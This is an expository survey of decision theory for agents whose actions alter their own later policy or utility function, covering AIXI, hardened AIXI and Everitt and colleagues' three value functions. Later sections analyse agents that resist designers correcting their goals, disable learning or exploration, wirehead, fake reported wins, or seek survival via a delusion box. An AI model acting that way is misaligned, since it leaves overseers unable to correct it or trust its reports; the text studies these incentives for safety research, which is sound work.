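# How an agent should value actions that change its own future policy

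## When an action changes what the agent will later do

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between actions based on their consequences. Most of the theory deals with consequences outside the agent, which leave its way of choosing unchanged. But some actions also change the agent. A person who drinks will choose worse for the rest of the evening, and a program with access to its own source code can replace the rule by which it chooses. Any such effect on an agent's own later conduct, deliberate or accidental, is usually called self-modification. Valuing such an action requires an assumption about what the agent will do afterwards, and theorists disagree about which assumption to make. Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, because that field has exact definitions of an agent and its surroundings.

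A small example contains most of the difficulty. An agent may drink or abstain. Drinking pays 2 at once. Then, whatever it did, the agent chooses between an act worth 10 and an act worth 0. If it abstained, it simply takes the 10. If it drank, then with probability $q$ a uniformly random choice replaces its own, and a random choice between 10 and 0 is worth 5 on average. So abstaining is worth 10, and drinking is worth

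$$2 + (1-q)\cdot 10 + q\cdot 5 \;=\; 12 - 5q .$$

The two options tie at $q = 0.4$. Below that the drink is worth having, and above it the agent does better to abstain. (A random choice still hits the good act half the time, so at the break-even point the agent runs a 20% risk of losing 10, which exactly cancels the 2 it gained.)

The sum is easy to compute, but it depends on $q$, which describes how the agent itself will behave, and the standard theory has no obvious place for such a number.

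### Policies, environments and value

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts with the standard definitions and then departs from them. A history $h$ is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, or more generally a probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ for each action $a$. The environment is whatever determines the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. If we treat the reward as part of the observation $o$, we can write the environment as a probability $\mu(o\mid h,a)$.

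The agent also has a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to the history at each step; in reinforcement learning that number is just the latest reward. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later utility count for less. With these in hand, the value of an action $a$ after history $h$, and the value of a policy after $h$, are

$$Q^{\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hao)+\gamma\,V^{\pi}(hao)\,\big|\,h,a\,\big],\qquad V^{\pi}(h)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}(h,a),$$

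where $hao$ is the old history with the new action and observation added, and the expectation runs over the observations that the environment may return. In words: an action is worth the utility expected at the next step plus the discounted value of carrying on from there, and a policy is worth the average of the actions it picks, each weighted by how likely the policy is to pick it. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value after every history. Everitt and colleagues keep each step's utility between 0 and 1, so that the discounted total can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The drinking example uses bigger numbers and needs no discount, since it is over in two steps.

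Each value depends on the one after it, so we can solve a short problem by working backwards from the end. We first find the value of the last choice, which is 10 for an agent in control of itself, and then add the reward from the earlier action.

The $\pi$ in $V^{\pi}(hao)$, on the right of the first formula, means that the agent is assumed to still follow $\pi$ after taking $a$, whatever $a$ was. This follows from the usual assumption that the agent or its designer chooses the policy once and nothing in the environment alters it afterwards. Under this assumption, actions can affect the agent only through what it observes. If we apply the formula naively to the drinking example and leave the loss of control out of the environment, it gives drinking a value of $2 + 10 = 12$ for any $q$.

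Learning alone does not break the assumption. A policy takes the entire history as its input, so it already includes how the agent changes its mind in response to evidence. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning algorithms that keep revising their estimates of what each action is worth. The action that such a program takes in a given situation changes over time, but the program is still one fixed rule from histories to actions, and self-modification in the relevant sense would be a change to the program itself.

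*Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the open problems in this area, illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Because he does not exist inside the game, he can treat himself as unchanging and indivisible. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is like Alexei. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is made of the same material, so events in that world, including her own actions, can damage or improve her. The definitions above fit Alexei, but every drinker is in Emmy's position.

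### Four ways for later conduct to change

Some changes to an agent's later behavior cause much more trouble for the definitions than others, so it helps to distinguish four kinds.

The mildest is noise between the action that the agent's rule outputs, its intended action, and the action that in fact happens, its executed action. A robot with a worn motor means to turn left and sometimes goes straight on. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, represent this by a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ happens in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. (A state is a summary of the situation that contains everything relevant to what comes next.) In the drinking example, for the choice that follows the drink,

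$$\mathcal{P}_A(a\mid\pi,\text{drunk}) = (1-q)\,\pi(a\mid\text{drunk}) + \tfrac{q}{2}.$$

Langlois and Everitt call $\pi$ the virtual policy and the resulting distribution over executed actions the empirical policy. A plainer name for the empirical policy is "the policy actually followed". The same function covers exploration noise, physical damage and the small errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheaper hardware.

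If the agent knows about this kind of noise, we need no new theory. We can treat the slip as part of the environment, so that the agent chooses an intended action and the environment occasionally fails to carry it out. The standard definitions then apply unchanged and give $12-5q$. Attributing the slip to the agent instead doesn't change this result, but the choice can matter a great deal when the agent has to learn $q$ from experience, because it can learn $q$ only if its model of the world can represent it.

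An action can also replace the agent's decision rule. This is a more drastic change than garbling the rule's outputs, because the old rule stops running. Everitt and colleagues model it by splitting each action into two parts, $a_t = (\check a_t,\, p_{t+1})$. The first part acts on the world, and the second names the policy the agent will use at the next step. An agent that never modifies itself keeps naming its current policy. The model uses names because actions can't contain every policy directly. If they could, there would be at least as many actions as policies, but policies are functions into the set of actions and always outnumber them. For the same reason, some policies have no name.

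Everitt and colleagues give examples of both deliberate and accidental policy changes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a rational design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected utility. A Mars rover that accidentally runs into a rock and damages its computer has also selected a new policy, in the model's sense. Everitt and colleagues admit that the model overstates an agent's abilities. Unlike a drinker, the agent in the model can adopt any named policy at any moment and knows exactly which policy each action will bring.

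One could still model a replaced rule as part of the environment, by describing a world that ignores everything the agent intends from now on and does something else. This description would be consistent, but it refers to intentions that no longer exist and obscures the most important question, which is whether the new rule is any good by the old one's standards.

Altering an agent's memory doesn't change its decision rule, but it corrupts the history to which the agent applies that rule. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, considers the extreme case, in which the environment rewrites the agent's whole memory at each step. The agent then applies a sound policy to a history that may never have happened. It can sometimes detect this, because any record of an action its policy would not have chosen must be false. But Orseau and Ring also prove that this check is weak.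 Their environment lets the history grow for a number of steps, cuts it back to halfway, changes the last observation and continues from there. Every remaining action still agrees with the policy, so the agent never notices the lost steps, however many accumulate. Altered memory can also corrupt the agent's beliefs, since the agent computes them from what it remembers.

Tampering with an agent's memory can change which policies are worth having, so it should not be treated as noise either. In the standard setting an agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always among the best. In the same paper, Orseau and Ring construct an environment that keeps resetting the agent to the same memory and rewards it only when its action differs from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing every time it is in the same memory state, so it never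 gets a reward. An agent that flips a coin between two actions is rewarded about half the time. An agent that might lose its memory therefore has a reason to randomise that an agent with a secure memory lacks.

The last kind of change depends on what the agent would have done. Suppose the host at the party can read the agent's policy. He serves a weak drink, with $q=0.2$, to guests who would refuse a second glass if he offered one, and a strong drink, with $q=0.9$, to guests who would accept. He never offers the second glass. Two guests can then take the same action after the same history, but the drink is worth 11 to one and 7.5 to the other, only because they would have responded differently to an offer he never makes.

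Moving the boundary cannot make the standard definitions fit this case. An environment, as defined above, responds to the history and the latest action, but the host responds to the agent's policy, which appears in neither. This makes him a policy-dependent environment. It is also why the function $\mathcal{P}_A$ takes the whole policy $\pi$ as an argument, rather than only the intended action. Langlois and Everitt give the example of a supervisor who inspects the inner workings of a neural network and lets it proceed only if satisfied. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more everyday case, self-driving cars whose style of driving other drivers have come to anticipate.

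### When the odds themselves are unknown

So far we have treated $q$ as known. But few people know how likely they are to lose control, and often they would have to take the action they are evaluating to find out.

The standard remedy is to put a probability distribution over $q$ and average. Because $12-5q$ is linear in $q$, only the mean of that distribution matters, and the agent drinks if the mean is below 0.4. Suppose the agent knows only that $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.9, and has no reason to prefer one distribution over that interval to another. With a flat distribution, the mean is 0.55 and the agent abstains. With a distribution that leans towards the lower end, the mean could easily be 0.35 and the agent would drink, so its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice of distribution.

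Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. The standard way to represent it is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its distributions. Closed means that it contains its own limits, so for the problems considered here the worst case is a member of the set. In the example, the set has one distribution for each admissible $q$. After a drink, the chance of ending up with the good act is $1-q/2$, which can be anything from 0.9 down to 0.55. Aryal and colleagues trace this way of modelling belief to Isaac Levi and Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability.

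An agent with a credal set $C$ has a whole range of expected values for each option. The bottom of the range is the lower expectation,

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_C[f] \;=\; \min_{P\in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P[f],$$

where $f$ is the utility that the option yields in each possible outcome. A maximin agent chooses the option whose lower expectation is highest. Drinking is worth as much as $12-5(0.2)=11$ and as little as $12-5(0.9)=7.5$. Abstaining is worth 10 whatever $q$ may be. The maximin agent compares 7.5 with 10 and abstains.

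The agent can follow this rule without believing that $q$ is 0.9. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the rule guarantees that the agent will do at least as well, on average, as the worst-case figure it used to choose. The drawback is that the favourable end of the interval has no influence on the choice. If the agent knew that $q$ lay between 0 and 0.41, it could gain as much as 2 by drinking and lose at most 0.05, yet a maximin agent would still abstain. That looks like bad judgment to most people, and it is the standard complaint against worst-case reasoning.

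The complaint loses some force if the agent can combine both kinds of uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a mixture with weights, which the agent averages over, from a set without weights, over which it takes the minimum. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the drink is ordinary, with $q=0.2$, and in the remaining 5% of cases has no idea what is in the glass, so that $q$ could be anything up to 1. The lower expectation of drinking is then $0.95\cdot 11 + 0.05\cdot 7 = 10.8$, and the maximin agent drinks. An unlikely danger that the agent can't specify therefore counts in proportion to its weight, and dominates only when the agent can't assign it a weight. Infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's theory of agents whose hypotheses are sets of distributions, builds on this combination.

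This framework leaves open two questions about how an agent should treat its own future conduct, whether or not it knows the odds. The first is how to represent the change. The agent could treat it as a feature of the environment, as part of the action, as something about itself that it must learn to predict, or as a set of possibilities without probabilities. The second is which future policy to use when computing an action's value. For example, suppose two agents with the same preferences face the same choice about the drink, with $q=0.5$. The agent that values drinking under the policy it intends to follow gets 12 and drinks, while the agent that values it under the policy it would actually follow gets 9.5 and abstains.

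## Planning as if future control were secure

Planning as if nothing will interfere with later choices works better than one would expect for agents that can lose control of themselves, provided that they know how their control might fail.

### Backward induction and AIXI

Backward induction means working backwards from the last choice, as in the drinking example. The agent assigns each later choice the value of its best option. For a drinker whose control is secure, the choice between the good act and the bad one is worth $\max(10,0)=10$. The agent never has to predict its own behavior, because it expects to do whatever it has worked out will be best.

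For an agent that stays intact, this expectation is usually correct. If the agent keeps its utility function and revises its beliefs only in response to what it observes, it will repeat the same calculation when the later choice arrives and get the same answer. But it also has to keep planning up to the same date. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that always looks exactly $h$ steps ahead and can press a button. Each press gives a reward of −1 at once, 10 after $h$ steps and −100 one step after that. The agent counts the 10 but not the −100, so it presses. It plans to press only once, because the 10 from any later press would fall outside the period it considers. But that period moves forward with the agent, so it presses again at every step. An agent that plans up to a fixed date doesn't have this problem.

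AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, applies backward induction to an unknown environment. As Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains, Bellman's equation (the general form of backward induction) solves the planning problem when the agent knows its environment. When it doesn't, AIXI substitutes a weighted mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate. Environments with shorter programs start with more weight, and the weights then shift towards the environments that predicted the observations well. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a planning formula that amounts to

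$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\;\xi(o_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward contained in observation $o_i$, and $o_{1:m}$ is the whole sequence of observations. The sums average over what the environment may return, and the maxima are the agent's own choices. They alternate because the agent sees $o_t$ before it chooses $a_{t+1}$ and can adapt to it. An action that brings useful information therefore gets credit for the better choices that it makes possible, and the agent needs no separate bonus for exploring.

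No program can carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats that as the main difficulty with AIXI, although no agent can score higher than AIXI on one formal measure of intelligence. Hutter reports that approximations of AIXI have learned to play Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

The double bar in $\xi(o_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$ separates the observations, which the mixture predicts, from the actions, which it takes as given. AIXI assigns no probabilities to its own actions, past or future. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it assumes that its policy is fixed and that no event in the world can overwrite it.

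### Building a known impairment into the environment

Suppose the agent knows how its intended actions turn into executed ones. Let $\kappa(a\mid s,b)$ be the probability that it executes $a$ when it intends $b$ in state $s$. If $P$ gives the chances of the next state and $R$ the reward, both for executed actions, then averaging over $\kappa$ gives new versions for intended actions:

$$P'(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \kappa(a\mid s,b)\,P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad R'(s,b)=\sum_a \kappa(a\mid s,b)\,R(s,a).$$

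The agent now has an ordinary planning problem in which it chooses among intentions, which by assumption it controls. Backward induction over $b$ finds the best policy available to it.

In the drinking example with $q=0.5$, an agent that intends the good act after the drink executes it with probability $1-q/2=0.75$, so the intention is worth 7.5. Intending the bad act is worth 2.5, because the agent would do the good act by accident a quarter of the time. Adding the drink's immediate reward of 2 to the better option gives 9.5, which is less than the 10 from abstaining, so the agent abstains. This calculation allows for clumsy execution but still assumes that the agent will later choose as well as it can.

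An agent that values the drink at 12 takes the maximum over executed actions instead. Langlois and Everitt prove that this mistake has the same effect whatever the impairment. They apply the standard optimality equation, in which each later step contributes the value of the best executed action, to environments where something alters the agent's actions. The solution is the best policy for the same environment without the alterations. An agent that plans this way (Q-learning learns the same policy) has no incentive to evade a supervisor who overrides it, which a designer may want, but it also won't avoid damaging itself.

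*Discovering Agents* (2022) expresses the correct treatment as a causal diagram. The agent's decision affects the next state only through a chance variable that represents the action after any override. If the agent knows how that variable behaves, its decision rule should account for it, and the agent generally does worse if it doesn't.

The method allows the impairment to depend on the situation and the intended action, but not on the agent's whole policy, so it doesn't cover the host who reads his guests' policies. The agent's hypotheses must also include the override. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) points out that Bayesian agents typically do well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. AIXI meets this requirement fairly easily for impairments. If one program can simulate the world and another the impairment, then a program that combines them is also in the mixture,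 with somewhat less weight because it is longer.

The most troublesome condition is that the agent must be able to learn about the override from its record of actions. For example, a drinker with $q=0.5$ who does not know $q$ has drunk on twenty evenings. He meant to do the good act every time and did it on fifteen. If his history records intentions, it contains twenty attempts at the good act, of which fifteen yielded 10 and five yielded 0. He can infer that an attempt after a drink is worth about 7.5, and he stops drinking. If his history records executed actions, it contains fifteen good acts that each yielded 10 and five bad acts that each yielded 0. That record is consistent with a world in which the good act always yields 10, so he goes on valuing the drink at 12. He has learned what bad acts yield but not how often he will commit them, and more evenings won't help.

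So whether a robot can learn about a fault depends on where the fault occurs. The robot with the worn motor records "turn left", sees that it went straight, and can learn that turning left is unreliable. If the fault is in the computer that selects the action, the record already contains the wrong action, and everything after it looks normal.

### Overheating and radiation

Soares gave an earlier example of how an agent's own hardware can cause trouble, called the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and can either take one, for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take them all, for a reward of 10. To crack the box, it must reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The box has a thermometer and destroys its contents if the agent gives off too much heat, leaving a reward of 0.

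Soares argues that none of the environments AIXI considers can represent this game. Those environments receive only the agent's actions, but the heat comes from the computation that produces them. If an efficient program and a wasteful one followed the same policy, only the efficient one would leave with ten prizes. The game is therefore even harder to fit into the standard definitions than the host at the party, who responds only to his guests' policies. Soares also finds it unclear how to score an agent in the game, because whether it could have cracked the box without overheating depends on the hardware it runs on.

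Wyeth (2025) argues in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the example is not very good. Any real machine would only approximate AIXI. If the approximation controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn that some of them produce heat, just as it learns the other effects of its actions. If it has no such control, the game is unfair, though it could still predict from experience of similar situations that it will heat up.

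This seems right about what AIXI-like agents could learn in practice. But Soares's complaint was mainly about the formal problem, and treating computations as actions changes that problem. The change also helps little with AIXI itself, which has unlimited computing power and so no reason to ration it. Wyeth accepts that the theory of AIXI cannot directly deal with agents with limited computing power.

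Wyeth suggests a better version of the game, in which overheating makes the hardware take decisions that the agent did not intend. A simpler case, which Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave. If the robot plans by AIXI's formula, it is like the drinker whose history records executed actions. It can learn exactly how much harm its bad actions did. But when it considers entering the room again, the formula assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, so it keeps going back in with a plan to behave properly.

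A designer could keep the robot out of the dangerous rooms by attaching a penalty to them. But the designer would have to foresee the danger from radiation and work out how large the penalty should be, and we wanted the robot to do that calculation.

### Hardened AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter devised a fix in which the agent ignores the actions in its record and recomputes what it would have chosen at each step. Wyeth had described the fix in an earlier post and now calls it hardened AIXI, by analogy with hardening electronics against radiation.

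Let $\pi^*$ be AIXI's policy. When two actions are equally good the planning formula doesn't settle which to take, so $\pi^*$ needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. Given its observations so far, the agent computes

$$b_1=\pi^*(\varnothing),\quad b_2=\pi^*(b_1o_1),\quad\ldots,\quad b_t=\pi^*(b_1o_1\cdots b_{t-1}o_{t-1}),$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty history, and then attempts $b_t$. The history it reasons from now pairs each intention with what followed. Suppose the robot has always intended to pick up debris, and its camera has shown its arm swinging into the wall whenever the radiation was high. Hypotheses in which radiation interferes between intention and movement will gain weight, and the robot's estimate of what it can achieve in those rooms will fall. It stays out if the expected damage is worth more than the cleaning.

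Hardened AIXI does exactly as well under corruption as ordinary AIXI does when the corruption is part of its environment. Let $f$ be the corruption, a rule that gives the probability of each executed action from the intended action and the history. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, and $\mu_f$ the environment that results from building $f$ into it. When hardened AIXI attempts $b_t$, the corruption turns $b_t$ into some executed action, and $\mu$ responds. Ordinary AIXI with no corruption, acting in $\mu_f$ after the same observations, would also attempt $b_t$ and would get each response with the same probability. This holds at every step, so the two agents have the same expected total reward. If $\mu$ and $f$ are both computable, $\mu_f$ is among ordinary AIXI's hypotheses.

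The repair also avoids a limit on what AIXI can represent. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so no hypothesis can simulate the agent itself. Hardened AIXI doesn't need such a hypothesis, because it supplies $b_t$ itself and the hypothesis only has to predict what happens to $b_t$. A second AIXI elsewhere in the world would still be a problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) raises this objection to AIXI in general, because assuming the world is computable rules out worlds that contain other AIXIs.

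Hardened AIXI can cope with quite strange faults. If something always swaps two of its actions, it learns to intend one in order to execute the other. Wyeth notes that self-reflective AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions, doesn't do this. Hardened AIXI can also model permanent loss of control, as a corruption that ignores the intended action from some moment on. But it must have some way to learn of such a danger in advance. If a robot's first dose of radiation would destroy its computer, the robot would have to generalise from milder faults, perhaps ones that engineers had caused deliberately in tests. Hardened AIXI also needs observations that show what it really did, since it no longer uses its record of executed actions.

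The agent still has to trust its memory of those observations. If that memory records an action the agent would not have chosen, Orseau and Ring treat this as proof that the record is false. Hardened AIXI can only treat it as a sign that something corrupted the action. If the environment has rewritten hardened AIXI's memory, the agent recomputes its intentions from a false history.

The repair also doesn't help when the host reads his guests' policies. A hardened drinker can learn how strong his drinks are, but he can't learn that he would get weaker ones if he were the kind of guest who refuses a second glass. His hypotheses describe the results of his actions, but not what would happen if his policy were different.

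A more practical difficulty is that a real robot could only approximate $\pi^*$, and would approximate it better with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute an old decision, get a better answer, and conclude that something had corrupted the original choice. It could then start to seek more computing power as protection against corruption. Whether it would do so is an open question.

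## Valuing the future under the policy that will really run

Hardened AIXI learns what happens to its intentions, but it assumes that the same decision rule will keep producing them. An agent that can replace its rule must also value the replacement. The natural proposal is to predict which policy will run after each action and compute the action's value under that policy. Everitt and colleagues expressed this proposal as a formula and compared it with two other formulas that a designer could easily write by mistake.

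### Changing the policy or the goal

In their model, each action pairs a move in the world with the name of the next policy. Correct predictions require each policy to choose a single action and then hand over to the next. A prediction that assumes the initial policy chooses every action can go wrong as soon as the agent names a different policy.

Everitt and colleagues also built a model in which an action specifies the agent's next utility function. The agent then behaves optimally according to the new function. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1, so every position then gets maximum utility, whether won or lost.

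Changing the utility function affects behavior by changing the policy. At least in the standard setting, it is as powerful as changing the policy directly, because any policy is optimal for the utility function that gives 1 when the latest action follows that policy and 0 when it doesn't. But a new utility function can also change how the agent scores the future, depending on how the designer wrote the value function.

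### Three value functions

Suppose an agent with policy $\pi$ and utility function $u$ is considering action $a$ after history $h$. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that $a$ would put in place, and $u'$ the utility function. The three candidates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u'(hao)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(hao)\,\big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hao)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(hao)\,\big]\\
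\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{re}}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hao)+\gamma\,V^{\mathrm{re},\pi'}(hao)\,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

where the expectation runs over the observations that the agent believes may follow, and each $V$ is the $Q$-value of whatever action the policy in its superscript picks.

A hedonistic agent scores each outcome by the utility function that it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the whole future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose every later action. This is the standard value function, applied to an agent that violates that assumption. The label "ignorant" describes the formula, so an agent could model self-modification accurately and still maximise the ignorant value. A realistic agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it computes what will happen under its next policy, $\pi'$. The realistic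 formula doesn't need a separate $\pi$, because the action already determines the next policy.

Suppose an agent must choose tomorrow between an act worth 10 and an act worth 0, on a utility scale from 0 to 20. It can modify itself only tonight, either by replacing its decision rule with a coin flip or by adopting a utility function that assigns 20 to anything it does tomorrow. With that utility function it would have no reason to prefer either act, so assume it would flip a coin in that case too. Nothing else that happens tonight matters, and there is no discounting.

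| What the agent does to itself tonight | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Replaces its decision rule with a coin flip | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Adopts a utility function that gives 20 to everything | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goals to ones that are easy to satisfy. The ignorant agent has no preference, so it may do any of the three, depending on how it breaks ties. Only the realistic agent has a reason not to modify itself.

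### What each agent does about self-modification

Everitt and colleagues prove the general result that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to adopt the utility function that gives 1 to every history. The agent then expects 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the maximum possible, whatever action it takes in the world alongside the modification. Correcting the agent's prediction of its later policy doesn't help, because the problem comes from scoring the future with the modified utility function $u'$. In the worst case, the agent ends up caring only about surviving to keep receiving maximum utility, and it could be hard to stop.

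For an ignorant agent, two actions that make the same move in the world but install different policies have the same value, because the agent expects the same observations after either action, scores them with the same utility function, and assumes the same policy will act on them. It therefore values an action that makes a good move just as highly when the action also wrecks the agent's own circuitry.

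The theorem about realistic agents takes more work. Suppose the initial policy $\pi_1$ is optimal by the realistic value for the initial utility function $u_1$. Then at every later step $t$, on the history $h$ that has actually occurred, the policy $\pi_t$ that is by then in charge satisfies

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h,\pi_1(h)),$$

where the subscript 1 means that $u_1$ does the scoring. In words, whatever the agent has turned itself into, it acts as well as the original would have acted, by the original's standards.

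The proof is by induction. Assume that $\pi_t$ chooses well, and suppose it names a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some possible observation. It could have taken the same action in the world and named $\pi_1$ instead. That would have been at least as good after every observation and strictly better after this one, so naming the worse successor can't have been optimal. The successor of a policy that chooses well therefore also chooses well.

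This doesn't forbid all self-modification. A realistic agent may rewrite itself to run faster while behaving the same way, and Everitt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the designer doesn't have to write a penalty that allows only such rewrites. The agent may also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it can't reach. They also admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because they measure performance by the expected $u_1$-utility of what the agent really does, which is also what the realistic value function computes. The theorem also shows that this performance survives any sequence of handovers, however the agent breaks ties.

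The same property causes problems if $u_1$ is wrong. A realistic agent resists designers who try to correct its utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goals by gradually changing $u_1$, it has a reason to make itself stop learning. If designers make it take occasional exploratory actions, it may remove the exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility by its current beliefs. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent. The chess player wouldn't set its utility function to 1, but the proof doesn't rule out that it would alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

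### When the agent cannot keep its policy

The theorem assumes that beliefs and utility functions don't depend on modifications as such. The agent doesn't enjoy or dislike being modified, and the world responds only to what the agent does, not to its policy. The host who reads his guests' policies breaks this assumption. Suppose a guest would enjoy a second glass, and so would accept one. With his current policy, the host's drink is worth 7.5 to the guest, so he does better to abstain and take the 10. If he could first turn himself into someone who refuses second glasses, the drink would be worth 11. Under realistic valuation, he should then make the change, although the new policy would act worse than the old one if anyone offered him a second glass.

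Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent might learn which policy each action will bring. Their model lets the agent switch policies without limit. They regard this as the hardest case, and argue that agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves can only be safer.

That argument works only if the agent can always combine a move with keeping its present policy, and an unwanted impairment removes that option. In their model, a drinker can accept the drink, name his present policy as his successor, and collect the full 12. A real drinker can't choose his successor. With $q=0.2$ the realistic value of drinking is $12-5q=11$, which beats abstaining, so a realistic agent drinks. One time in five it ends up following a coin flip, which is worth 5 by its own standards, when the original policy would have got 10. The theorem's conclusion is false here, although the agent made no mistake.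 The proof fails at the step that compares making a move and getting a bad successor with making the same move and keeping the old policy.

The realistic formula still holds. When the agent doesn't know which policy an action will leave it with, it can average over the possibilities, and the value is still its expected present utility under the policy it actually follows. A weaker form of the theorem also holds, in which the agent accepts an impairment only if it is part of the best available option by the agent's present standards. In making this choice, the agent takes its later failings as given, as the philosophers known as actualists recommend.

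In the original theorem, an ignorant agent is indifferent to damage, but when the damage is bundled with a bonus, the agent prefers the damage. It values the drink at 12 for every $q$, so it drinks even when control is certain to fail. A hedonistic agent would likewise accept real losses to get a utility function that gives higher scores, provided the higher scores made up for the losses.

### Earlier models

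Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already used the realistic way of valuing policies. In his model a policy maps a history to an action and a next policy, $\pi(h)=\langle a',\pi'\rangle$, and its value is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha'),\qquad v(\pi,ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(\pi,hao),$$

where $\rho$ gives the agent's beliefs about observations. Hibbard proved that an agent which maximises this value never modifies itself. If changing policy were strictly better, it would have to be strictly better after some observation, but the existing policy already picks the best action and successor after every observation.

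His proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and an agent that changes policy only for a strict improvement. Under the last condition, even an ignorant agent would never change its policy, because it is indifferent between modifications. Everitt and colleagues point this out, and their theorem improves on Hibbard's mainly by dropping that condition.

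Hibbard also noticed that his theorem seems to forbid an agent from improving its beliefs. He replied that an agent can't assess a better way of predicting by looking ahead, because it would have to rely on its existing predictions. It improves its predictions by checking how well they fitted its history, which the standard framework already includes.

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring let the environment read the agent's code but not write it, and introduced a bargain called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent is offered a greater reward than it could get any other way, on condition that it makes itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, and does badly if it was wrong about the offer. An agent that values the future realistically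 therefore won't necessarily want to stay intact. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't apply, because the environment here rewards the modification itself.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, then let the environment write the agent's code as well. Their agent values each future under whatever program the environment returns, so it is realistic in the sense used here. They also give it a "delusion box", which lets it alter its observations, including its reward. Suppose the only possible programs are the original and a simpleton that always sets the observed reward to 0. The original program can use the box to show itself a reward of 1 at every step. Reward is then 1 exactly when the original program was running, so an agent that maximises reward behaves like one whose only goal is to preserve its code.

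Ring and Orseau make this argument about a special case and assume the agent already knows its environment. Even so, the argument shows that realistic valuation alone can't prevent the survival-seeking that Everitt and colleagues feared from hedonistic agents. Survival-seeking arises if the agent can fake its reward and has to keep existing to do so.

Unwanted impairment fits most easily into a later model. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, let the agent propose its next policy as part of its action, and let the environment return the policy that will actually run. In slightly simplified notation, the value is

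$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a)\sum_{o,\,\pi'}\rho(o,\pi'\mid h,a)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(hao)+V(\pi',hao)\big],$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. (The policy takes no history as input because it contains the agent's memory.) A drinker proposes to stay as he is. With probability $1-q$ the environment returns the same policy, for a total of 12, and with probability $q$ it returns a coin flip, for a total of 7. The average is $12-5q$, the figure we got by treating the slip as part of the world.

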